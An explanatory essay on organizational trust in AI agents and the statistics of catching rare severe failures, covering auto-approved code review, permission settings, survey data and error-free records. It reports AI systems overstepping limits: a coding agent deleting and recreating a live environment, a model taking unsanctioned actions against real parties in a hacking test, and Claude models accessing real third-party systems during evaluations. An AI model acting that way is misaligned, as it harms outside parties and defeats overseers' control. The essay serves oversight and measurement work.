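# How organizations gain and lose trust in AI systems, and what this means for catching rare severe failures

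## What it means for an organization to trust an AI system

Trust in an AI system is the willingness to depend on it where its failure would do harm. It matters to organizations because many AI systems now work as agents that run commands, edit files and change databases themselves, while earlier software mostly advised a person who then acted. Organizations that use an agent have to decide how much it may do before someone checks, and in practice they tend to decide this from experience. People check less and permit more while the system works without visible error, then pull back, sometimes sharply, after a bad failure. Severe misbehavior, meaning an unauthorized action that could do serious or irreversible harm, is harder to handle because it is rare, and an organization can go a long time without finding out whether its checks would stop it.

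Software firms have gone furthest in letting agents act alone. *AI is approving our pull requests* describes how Intercom, which sells customer-service software, came to do this. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a second engineer traditionally reads before it goes live. Intercom built an AI reviewer that splits this reading among several sub-agents. One compares the change with its stated purpose, another looks for safety problems, and another looks for errors of logic. The company first ran a pilot of just over 100 pull requests and had to revert (undo) none of them. In the first four weeks of the wider rollout, 497 changes went live without human review. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote the code, and the AI reviewer approved it. By the time of the post, more than 19% of all pull requests went through this way, and code reached customers an average of 12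 minutes after it was approved and merged.

Intercom kept some safeguards. The AI reviewer refuses large changes, any engineer can ask for a human reader, and whoever ships a change must watch it go live and be ready to undo it. The company also argued, fairly, that the old system was worse than it looked, since overloaded engineers skim and click "approve", and human reviewers had passed every product change that later caused an outage. It reports a revert rate of 0.53% for backend code written by AI, against 5.39% for code written by people. The post doesn't adjust for difficulty, though, and engineers may well keep the harder changes for themselves. A more serious problem is that people revert a change only after noticing a fault in it, so a change that opened a security hole nobody noticed would count as a success in all these figures.

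### Trust, reliance and calibration

Intercom changed a rule about who must approve what. That doesn't show whether its engineers trust the AI reviewer, and researchers use different terms for the two.

The most widely used definition of trust comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions because it expects the other to do something that matters to it, whether or not it can monitor or control the other. Under this definition, a party needs little trust when it has little to lose. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts if a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm. Similarly, a firm that runs a coding agent on a disposable copy of its systems hardly needs to trust the agent. Predictability isn't enough for trust either.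 A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but that doesn't make employees more willing to bring it to him.

Engineers who study how people work with machines took up the idea and separated it from behavior. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In their account, beliefs about a system shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to the behavior, reliance, if circumstances allow. Circumstances often interfere, as when an operator trusts an automatic controller but has no time to switch it on. An engineer can also rely on code without having formed much of a view about it, as when he approves a change he has only skimmed.

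The two definitions differ slightly, since Lee and See would class a willingness to be vulnerable as an intention that results from trust. For organizations, this difference matters less than what the definitions share. Trust is a willingness to depend on the system, based on what one expects of it, and reliance is what people then do, such as accepting its output, skipping a check, or letting it act alone.

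How much an organization should trust a system depends on how the system will actually perform on the task at hand, and trust that matches this performance is calibrated. Lee and See give the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as an example of too much trust. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of too little trust is a paper mill where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Too much trust often builds through complacency, which means checking a system less than its risks justify because it has worked well so far. Too little trust can follow a single conspicuous error, because a failure tends to lower trust more than a success raises it, a tendency known as trust asymmetry.

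Calibration also depends on what people are trusting. Lee and See call trust specific when it follows the capability of each function of a system, and changes in that capability over time, rather than one overall impression. For example, a coding agent may deserve trust to reword a help page without approval, but not to delete customer records. Lee and See also distinguish three grounds for trust: what the system has done so far (performance), how it works (process), and what its designers built it for (purpose). A count of reverts is evidence only about performance. Trust tends to be stable when it has several of these grounds and can be volatile when it has only one.

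### How an organization's trust differs from a person's

Mayer and his coauthors modeled one individual's trust in another, and Lee and See also start from a person's attitude. An organization has many people with differing attitudes rather than one attitude of its own. Its permissions, approval rules, staffing, budgets, and contracts determine how far all of them rely on a system, whatever they think of it.

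An organization's trust in an AI system is easiest to see in its approval rules. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026) describes the practice of the Anthropic team that builds Claude Code, a coding agent. A classifier assigns each change to a tier that requires zero, one or two human approvers, and some parts of the code always require a person. The team tracks how many human approvals a change needs and how long it waits for them, and tries to reduce both. It also checks that the rates of reverts and incidents don't rise, because a rise would mean the team had only moved the human work to a later stage. From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share reverted fell by over 40%. Unless an engineer steps in, the tier determines how much checking a change gets, whether she admires the agent or is wary of it.

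Automatic approval of code changes is spreading. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) describes a Meta system that merges low-risk changes automatically after safety checks, risk scoring and a language model's review. The PyTorch project, which develops an open-source machine learning toolkit, has adopted a version in which an AI reviewer can approve changes from the project's maintainers.

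People's beliefs do shape such rules. For *Making Sense of AI Limitations*, Übellacker (2025) interviewed seven experts who had introduced AI into organizations. In their experience, employees who encountered an AI system's limits first-hand developed more realistic expectations and often more trust, and adoption lasted better where the organization turned those lessons into formal governance. The interviews suggest how this happens, but seven are too few to show how often it does.

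A rule based on a belief about an AI system can outlast that belief. The people who set the rule change jobs, and the system changes too, sometimes without anyone revisiting the rule. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, describes an Amazon agent whose underlying model is a setting that engineers can switch. With a design like that, engineers can switch models without reconsidering permissions, so a new model can have access that was granted because of an older model's performance. Staffing can also make a rule harder to reverse, though more slowly. A team that plans for one approver per change will hire for one, and a year later it may not have enough reviewers to go back to two.

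Through contracts, a firm's customers can come to rely on an AI system that the firm trusts. Before scaling up, Intercom worked with its auditors to confirm that AI approvals would meet the security and privacy standards it certifies against, including SOC 2, which business customers often ask of their software suppliers. A customer who accepts that certificate now relies in part on the AI reviewer, probably without knowing it exists.

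An organization can rely on a system more than anyone in it intended. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the company's coding agent Kiro make changes to a system that customers used. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed, according to a Financial Times report summarized by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Amazon disputes much of this. It says that the event affected one cost-reporting service in one of 39 regions, and that the cause was a misconfigured role, a mistake that could happen with any tool. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes the company as saying that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. If that is right, the agent got its access through a permission setting, without anyone having concluded that it should be trusted with that much.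 Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

Elsewhere at Amazon, Somarouthu's team gives much less freedom to an agent that also runs on Kiro. When an alarm goes off at night, the agent searches logs, tests explanations and writes up a diagnosis, in one case within 14 minutes. It has read-only access to the cloud accounts it examines, 96.9% of its operations only read data, and an engineer decides what to do about the diagnosis. This description and the December outage are eight months apart, and Amazon tightened its rules in between, so timing explains part of the difference. Still, whether Amazon trusts Kiro depends on the team, the task and the credentials the agent holds.

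### Why rare failures give so little feedback

Whether an organization is right to rely on an AI system depends heavily on how well it checks the system's actions, which a few quantities can measure. Suppose human reviewers examine all 10,000 actions an agent takes, and 2 of those actions are severe. The prevalence of severe actions is then 2 in 10,000, or 0.02%. Suppose also that the reviewers catch half of the severe actions and wrongly flag about 1% of the harmless ones.

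| | Severe actions | Harmless actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer flags it | 1 (caught) | 100 (false alarms) | 101 |
| Reviewer passes it | 1 (miss) | 9,898 | 9,899 |
| Total | 2 | 9,998 | 10,000 |

The detection rate is the share of real failures that the reviewers catch, which here is 1 of 2, or 50%. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for it. These reviewers judge 9,899 of the 10,000 actions correctly, or 98.99%, but a reviewer who approved everything without reading it would be 99.98% accurate without catching either failure.

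The organization sees only the top row, which contains 101 flags, one of them real. The missed severe action is among 9,899 approved actions that all look alike, and nobody will find it unless it does visible damage and somebody traces the damage back. The organization can't work out the detection rate without knowing how many severe actions were missed. One catch could come from a perfect reviewer if there was one severe action, or from a poor reviewer if there were five.

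Even an organization that knew about both severe actions would learn little about how reliably its reviewers catch them. Reviewers with a 50% detection rate will catch both one time in four, and reviewers with a 90% detection rate will miss at least one about one time in five. Shorter stretches of work are even less informative because most contain no severe action. At this prevalence, a batch the size of Intercom's 497 changes would contain none about nine times in ten, and the batch would then look the same whether the reviewer was excellent or inattentive.

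Reviewers do get plenty of feedback about false alarms. In the example, they delay harmless work 100 times, and each time a colleague has a reason to complain. They get one reward for a catch and no penalty for a miss that nobody has found. Their day-to-day experience therefore gives them an incentive to flag less.

Common errors are easier to measure. If 5% of the same 10,000 actions contained an ordinary bug, 500 actions would be affected. Many of the bugs would surface within days, and the organization would soon have a reasonable estimate of how many its reviewers miss. A guardrail that tracks reverts and incidents is good at detecting these failures. It provides much weaker evidence about severe ones, because a reviewer who reliably spots ordinary bugs may not recognize an unauthorized action that leaves the program working.

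### What kind of evidence exists

Most of the careful measurements of trust and reliance come from laboratory experiments, which usually put one person in front of one system for a short session. The experimenter knows which outputs are wrong and can count exactly how many the person misses, which an organization can seldom do. The experiments leave out nearly everything described above about permissions, staffing and contracts. In 2004, Lee and See thought that organizational and cultural context probably shaped trust in automation, but they found very little research that had tested this.

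Evidence about whole organizations is messier. Surveys reach many firms but depend on how respondents explain their own failures. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites a report suggesting that four in five organizations have had outages because of AI code, but that figure doesn't show how many outages the same firms would have had with code written by people. Usage data, such as Intercom's revert rates or the Claude Code team's, are more exact, but they come from companies describing their own success, and Anthropic sells Claude Code.

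Incident databases collect failures across firms, mostly from the news, so they include claims that are disputed. *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) is an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Its AI-written summary attributes at least two outages to unauthorized changes by the coding tool, Kiro. Amazon calls the claim of a second outage "entirely false" and blames access controls for the first. Anyone counting such entries would be treating one side of a dispute as data.

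Case histories give the most detail on how a decision was made, but outsiders often cannot check them. The Decoder, an AI news site, notes that the Financial Times account of the December outage came from four people familiar with the matter. Amazon holds the internal records. Cases also enter the literature because something went wrong and somebody noticed. A severe action that review missed and that did no visible damage will not appear in any of these sources, yet it is the event an organization would most need to know about to judge its own oversight.

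## Measuring trust by what people and organizations do

An organization can ask its staff how much they trust an AI system, and it can use the system's logs to measure how far they rely on it. In its manual mode, a coding agent such as Claude Code asks the user for permission before it runs a command or edits a file. From the logs, an organization can work out how often and how quickly users approve these requests, how often they turn the requests off, and how long the agent works before somebody steps in. These figures tend to change as trust grows, but they also change for reasons unrelated to trust, such as a better model or a changed setting. Much of the public data comes from Anthropic and concerns its own product.

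### Approval rates and review times

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company suspects that many people click through by reflex. It points out that users of the same product reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are able to push back.

The 97% approval rate is weaker evidence of inattention than it looks, because most commands that an agent proposes are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. The comparison with plans helps, but users may reject a plan because they would rather solve the problem another way, while they seldom have a preference about how the agent lists the files in a folder. Testing whether users read the prompts requires inserting a command that they ought to refuse, as Anthropic did in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers.

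Changes in the approval rate are also hard to interpret. The rate rises if a new model proposes fewer bad commands, or if people give the agent easier work. It should fall when users exempt routine commands from approval, because people then review only the unusual ones. If a team exempts its routine commands and its rate stays at 97%, the team may therefore have become less careful.

Time per review can help separate these cases. If reviewers take half as long as they used to over changes of the same size and type, they are probably reading less, though they might also know the code better or the agent might have started writing clearer summaries. Very short times are more informative than long ones, because nobody can read a 300-line change in four seconds, while a long time may include a break.

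### Standing permissions and changed defaults

Users can also write a rule that lets an agent run a certain type of command without asking each time. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had such a rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Nearly all of these users had made the rule very broad. About 5% of active users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed something like "any Python program", which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can also delete files or send data elsewhere. The share of users with a rule was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.

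A standing permission is stronger evidence of reliance than a single approval, because the user gives up the chance to review later actions. But a rule that someone adds out of irritation stays in the settings file until she deletes it, so the total can rise for months without anyone's trust growing. Anthropic's figure that 62% of users have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" has a similar problem, since one click puts a user in that group permanently. A deployer would learn more from how many rules users add each month, how broad those rules are, and how many old ones users remove.

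A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses all permission prompts. Using this mode takes little trust on a disposable copy of a system, but much more on a laptop from which the agent can reach the company's passwords. To measure trust, an organization therefore has to record the environment as well as the mode.

Product defaults can affect behavioral measures of trust more than anything else does. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans. In this mode, an automated monitor reviews each action and blocks the risky ones, so the user no longer approves actions one by one. In late October, the company began extending the default to most of its Claude apps. The share of actions that ran without human approval probably jumped around those dates, even if no user trusted the agent more. Enterprise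 customers had to opt in at first, so two teams could have had different shares in August only because their employers had bought different plans.

### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people's use of Claude Code varies with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full auto-approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

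Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. Beginners approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, and they may have developed better instincts about when to do so. If they had stopped watching, interruptions would probably have fallen.

The same figures are compatible with less checking, however. A user who approves each action by hand can refuse any of them, while a user who auto-approves can stop an action only if she is watching. She will therefore interrupt more often, even if she stops fewer actions in total. Suppose that experience didn't change how people behave within each mode, and that sessions in both modes had the same number of turns. The move from 20% to 40% auto-approval would then produce the whole rise in interruptions if people interrupted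 1% of turns in manual sessions and 21% in auto-approved ones. A gap that wide seems unlikely to come from the mode alone, so something else probably contributed. Users may have developed sharper instincts, or they may have taken on harder tasks, a possibility Anthropic mentions.

Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. People interrupted most often (32%) to supply missing technical context or corrections, and in another 17% of cases because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These are mostly ordinary ways of steering work. A person can pay close attention to whether the agent is solving the right problem and still miss that it has copied a password.

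On balance, the study supports the claim that experienced users still monitor and steer agents. It doesn't show how much severe misbehavior they would catch, with or without auto-approval. Unlike approval, interruption often comes after the action. This hardly matters for a mistaken edit to a file, but Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its programming interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. To prevent one of these by interrupting, a user has to anticipate it.

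The comparison also has a selection problem. It covers accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was an unusually heavy user. People who were disappointed with the agent early on probably stopped using it before then. The share of auto-approved sessions could therefore rise with experience even if no individual user changed their habits. Manual approval was also the default, so some beginners may have wanted to give the agent more autonomy but not yet found the setting.

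Among Anthropic's own staff, however, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The company treats more interruptions among its customers as a sign of active monitoring, and fewer interventions among its employees as a sign of a better agent. Both explanations are plausible, and the measures differ, since one compares users by experience and the other follows a workforce over time. But a deployer who treats both a rise and a fall as good news can't use interruptions as a warning signal. It needs to consider them alongside another measure, such as how many harmful actions people stopped in time.

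### How long the agent works alone

The median turn in Claude Code, meaning a stretch of unattended work, lasts around 45 seconds. Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It rose smoothly across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. The figure then fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic guesses that heavy users became a smaller share of the user base, which doubled by mid-February, and that people had returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

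Turns can get shorter even as people delegate more, because a faster model or an agent that splits the job among helpers finishes the same job sooner. More ambitious tasks make turns longer.

The user's skill also affects how much an agent does per prompt. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions and rated, on a five-point scale, how well each user seemed to understand the task. A novice's prompt typically led to about 5 agent actions, and an expert's to about 12. After controlling for factors such as the kind of work, its value, and the model, each step up the scale was associated with only 9% more actions, or about 40% more from bottom to top. Most of the raw gap therefore seems to come from differences in what experts and novices were doing and which model they used. The work also changed over time. From October 2025 to April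 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and the estimated value of the average session rose by 27%. A firm's agents could therefore run for longer because its staff gave better instructions or assigned them different work, even if trust in the agents had barely changed.

Anthropic also concludes from the February data that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, but its evidence is about finishing tasks, not avoiding rare severe actions.

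### Why people use systems they say they distrust

Surveys avoid some of these problems but have others. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs a large yearly survey. Its *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) reported that 84% of developers used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share who distrusted the accuracy of the output rose from 31% to 46%. The contrast is sharper without those who only planned to use AI. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that actual use rose from 62% in 2024 to 79% in 2025.

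Distrust and use might rise together for several reasons. People who use a tool every day run into more of its mistakes, and in the 2025 survey 45% complained that debugging AI-generated code takes too long. Some people use AI because their employer wants them to. The survey question also matters, because someone who thinks AI output is often wrong can still sensibly use it all day for work she can check in a minute.

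The latest survey, from October 2026, captures this last point better, because it let people attach conditions to their trust. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses, about 14,300 of them to the question on trust:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16% |
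| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 7% |

The most popular answer barely counts as trust by Mayer and his coauthors' definition, because someone who verifies the output isn't very vulnerable to it. She becomes vulnerable when she stops verifying, which she could do without changing her survey answer. Developers also tend to use AI where they can check its work. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know well, but only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems, where a mistake is harder to catch in time.

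Stack Overflow's new trust figure of more than 87% isn't comparable with the earlier 31%, although Stack Overflow presents the change as a huge increase. The 87% counts everyone who trusts AI under any condition, including those who trust it only for low-risk tasks. It also doesn't show whether distrust has kept rising since 2025. Comparing 2024 with 2025 has problems too, because the answer options also changed between those years. ADTmag (2026), a trade publication, quotes two Stack Overflow summaries of the 2025 results, one giving trust as 29% and the other as 33%, so changes of a few points mean little. As Our World in Data notes, frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey, so the respondents are not a random sample of developers.

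People may also describe their oversight as stricter than their settings make it. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports a smaller survey of 1,100 people in April. Use of agents at work had risen to 59%, from 31% in 2025, yet 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% said they block agents from making unapproved changes to a system. These answers seem to conflict with Anthropic's finding that about half of command-line users have a standing rule for shell commands, but the two sources cover different people, and the survey respondents may all have been honest. A developer with a rule that allows any Python program can truthfully say that he blocks unapproved changes, since he approved them all in advance. His employer would have to look at the settings file to see what he had approved.

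### Trust and distrust inside one airline

Firm-wide averages can also hide what individual departments are doing. *In Artificial Intelligence (AI) We (Dis)Trust* is a case study of a European airline, under the pseudonym BlueSky, based on 21 interviews in three departments and a week of observation. The airline's systems were prediction and pricing models rather than agents. One of the researchers used to work there. The study treats distrust as an expectation of harm that can exist alongside trust, and found both in all three departments.

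An airline's revenue department at first let its pricing system only recommend fares and raise alerts. On one route, the system kept recommending higher prices despite a low-cost competitor. The analysts tried the higher prices, and to their surprise the flights still filled up. After further tests, they let the system set fares on similar routes by itself, and the head of the department wanted "as little intervention in the system as possible". Then a train accident left people in one region with no other way to travel, and the system raised fares as demand surged. The analysts halted it and revised its rules. They still thought it was good at maximizing revenue, which it had done after the accident. Afterwards, they left routine pricing to the system and stepped in where fairness or the airline's reputation was at stake.

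Before the accident, a log of overrides would have shown reliance growing steadily, and the revenue figures would have seemed to justify it. The airline could not have learned about the problem with the fares from either, because the situation that exposed it had not yet occurred.

In the cargo project, the data scientists trusted their model from the start. It once predicted 450 kg of free space on a flight. The cargo manager sent only 350 kg to the airport, and even that could not go on board. The 100 kg he held back is a measure of his distrust that a simple record of whether he used the forecast would not have shown. The team later began comparing predictions with what the aircraft had carried, and built in buffers.

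The customer analysts had great confidence in their model too, and avoided intervening in it for fear of adding human bias. It sorted customers into 11 groups that the marketing department couldn't interpret, so marketing made little use of them. Marketing had no particular objection to AI, although usage data would have made it look distrustful. It needed results it could understand, and the analysts then reworked the groups with its help. One firm's experience can't show how common any of this is, but it suggests that a deployer should break its figures down by department and task before treating them as a measure of trust.

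### What to log each month

A deployer can rule out some of the other explanations by following the same people over time, comparing similar tasks, and marking on its charts when a model or a default changed. Any fixed threshold would be a guess at this stage, so the table lists directions of change, each with an innocent explanation to rule out.

| Monthly measure | Worrying change | Rule out first |
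|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, by type of action | Holds steady or rises after standing permissions have removed the routine prompts | A new model that proposes fewer bad actions |
| Share of sessions without human approval | Rises on live systems or customer data | A changed product default |
| Standing permissions added and removed | Broad rules pile up and nobody removes any | A shared settings file that added them all at once |
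| Time per review, for changes of similar size | Falls, especially to a few seconds for large changes | Clearer summaries, or code the reviewer knows well |
| Interruptions per 100 unattended turns | Fall as runs get longer, or come more often after the damage | Easier tasks or a more capable model |
| Length of the longest unattended runs | Grows where the agent can do something irreversible | Bigger tasks or a slower model |
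| Irreversible actions that no person approved | Any rise | More work of that kind overall |

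## Working out how much trust an error-free record supports

An organization whose agent has completed 10,000 tasks without a severe failure can quickly calculate how high the agent's failure rate might still be. For rare failures, the result is usually higher than people expect. The calculation also relies on assumptions that AI deployments tend to violate, mostly in ways that make a record look better than it is.

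### The rule of three

Suppose that every task carries the same small probability p of a severe failure, and that the tasks are independent, so a failure in one makes a failure in another no more or less likely. The agent gets through one task safely with probability 1 − p, and through n tasks with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean record would be a big coincidence. Statisticians conventionally rule out any p that would make the coincidence less than 5% likely. The largest p they can't rule out satisfies

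(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. After n independent tasks without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

| Clean tasks | Upper bound on failure rate | Severe failures this allows in the next million tasks |
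|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

So 10,000 clean tasks are compatible with up to 300 severe failures in the next million tasks. To support a severe failure rate of at most one in a million, an organization needs about 3 million clean tasks, which would take more than eight years at 1,000 tasks a day. Intercom's first 497 changes without human review would only support an upper bound of about 0.6% on the severe failure rate, even if the company were certain that none of them caused a severe failure.

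The bound isn't an estimate of the true failure rate, which could be zero. But an agent that fails on average once in 10,000 tasks would still complete 10,000 tasks without a failure about 37% of the time.

Only tasks in which a severe failure was possible should count towards n. An agent that could only reword help pages could not have deleted the customer database, however badly it behaved. If only 1% of the 10,000 tasks gave the agent a chance to do serious harm, n is 100 and the bound is 3%. If future work resembles past work, the upper limit on severe failures stays the same, because a million similar tasks would include 10,000 dangerous ones, and 3% of those is again 300. But if the organization responds to the clean record by giving the agent more access, and every one of the next million tasks gives it a chance to do serious harm, the same record is consistent with up to 30,000 severe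 failures.

### What engineers concluded about software and vehicles

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. A common target for flight-critical systems is one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies in parallel would still take 340 years. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing could not establish such rates. They also considered a popular alternative, having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If the versions failed independently, the combined failure rate would be tiny. But experiments had found that separately written programs fail on the same inputs more often than independence would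 predict, and confirming independence to the required precision would itself take an infeasible amount of testing.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that if an engineer starts with no strong opinion about a program's failure rate, and the program then runs for some time without failing, it has only about a 50% chance of running that long again without failing. A year without failure is therefore decent evidence that the program will get through another month, but not another century.

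For cars, the target is easier to state because human drivers provide a benchmark. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. An autonomous fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to do this. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

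AI agents produce records much faster than aircraft or cars do. A large vendor may see 3 million tasks a day across all its customers, so it may be able to collect the sample size that the aviation engineers could not. It is harder to establish whether those tasks meet the assumptions behind the rule. A single deployer has the same difficulty and usually has too few tasks as well.

### How a prior helps

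An organization usually has some opinion about the failure rate before it sees the record. Bayesian statistics expresses that opinion as probabilities, called a prior, and combines it with the record. In one convenient form, the prior counts as a number of clean tasks already completed. If the prior is worth N clean tasks and the record contains n, the bound on the failure rate becomes roughly 3/(N + n). To support a rate of one in a million after 10,000 clean tasks, the prior has to be worth 2.99 million tasks. The record then supplies about 0.3% of the evidence, and the rest comes from what the organization already believed.

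A different kind of prior makes it clearer which failures a clean record can rule out. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that an agent never takes destructive actions, and give a 10% chance to a hidden flaw that makes it do so occasionally. If the flaw would cause a failure about once in 1,000 tasks, 10,000 clean tasks reduce its probability from 10% to about one in 200,000. If it would cause a failure about once in 100,000 tasks, the same record reduces its probability only from 10% to 9.1%. Good experience is therefore strong evidence against frequent failures and nearly worthless against rare ones. (A first failure changes the calculation much more, since it eliminates the possibility that the agent never fails.)

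The engineers need some reason for their 90%. It could come from knowing how the system works, from tests that gave it real chances to fail, or from experience with similar systems. Anthropic uses all of these in its *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses whether its models could cause a catastrophe. It claims, for example, that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes it unlikely that the current ones have "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", meaning a strong hidden tendency to act against their developers' intentions across many situations. This is a reasonable way to form a prior, but it assumes that new models resemble old ones in the relevant respect. Anthropic lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". If they do, experience with smaller models should count for many fewer clean tasks than it seems to.

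A prior also has to rest on evidence from outside the record. Engineers who are 90% sure of an agent because it has behaved well for six months can't count those six months again as new evidence.

### Updates, new permissions and shared faults

The rule of three assumes that the system that earned the record will also do the next task. But vendors replace models every few months. Anthropic had Mythos 5 ready for outside evaluation by June 2026, and by mid-November it had published safety results for Mythos 5.2. A firm that runs 1,000 tasks a day would complete about 150,000 in five months, so even with an error-free record, the upper bound would still be 20 severe failures per million tasks when the next version arrived.

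Strictly, n then goes back to zero. In practice the old record still informs the prior for the new model, but nobody has a good way to calculate how much. A minor update that fixes formatting probably preserves most of the record's value, while a new model with better planning might preserve little, and the deployer often can't tell which kind of update it has received. Changes to the agent's instructions or tools raise the same problem, even if the model doesn't change.

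Tasks and permissions also change, and how often a model misbehaves can depend heavily on its situation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran 43 trials of Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of the 43 runs (21%). This does not mean a fifth of ordinary coding tasks would go the same way, but a firm with 10,000 clean coding tasks would be wrong to assume a rate below 0.03% once it assigned the agent security work on an open network.

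Organizations tend to give an agent more permissions because its record is clean, so the record usually dates from when the agent could do less damage than it can now.

The independence assumption fails too, because thousands of running agents may be copies of one model. If a certain phrase in a document causes one copy to delete files, it will probably have the same effect on many others, and 10,000 tasks that never included the phrase are no evidence about it. Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this. If tasks come in groups of m similar ones, and the correlation between outcomes within a group is r, then n tasks are worth about

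n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. With 10,000 tasks in groups of 100 and a correlation of 0.1, the record is worth about 917 tasks, and the bound rises from 0.03% to 0.33%. An organization with a clean record has no failures from which to estimate r, so it has to guess. Correlation also changes how the harm arrives. For a firm that runs 1,000 tasks a day, an average of 300 failures per million tasks could mean one every few days, or none for three years and then about 300 in a single day.

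### Failures that nobody notices

A record without visible failures is evidence of reliability only if somebody would have noticed a failure. If reviewers detect a share d of severe failures, the probability of seeing none in n tasks is (1 − dp)^n, and the bound becomes 3/(dn). For 10,000 tasks with no detected failures, the bound is 0.06% if reviewers detect 50% of severe failures and 0.6% if they detect 5%. An organization that doesn't know its detection rate can't calculate this bound, which is one reason to plant errors and audit random samples.

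Even a company that searches for past incidents can have an incomplete record of them. In four cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorized access to real third-party systems. The evaluation instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic found three of these cases in July after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the logs of what a model did. The search missed another set of transcripts with internet access. In August, while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic came across that set and found a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January.

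Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents, with no others of similar or worse severity. This is much better evidence than the July scan, but 481 million is too high a value for n because most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access. Only 9.2 million passed a first filter for signs such as web addresses. That figure is closer to the number of real opportunities for an incident, though many of those transcripts probably offered no opportunity either.

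The detection rate of the wider scan is also uncertain. It found all four known incidents, but a scan that catches only 47% of such incidents would find four out of four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these four when it ran the scan, and incidents it already knew how to recognize may have been easier to find than unknown ones.

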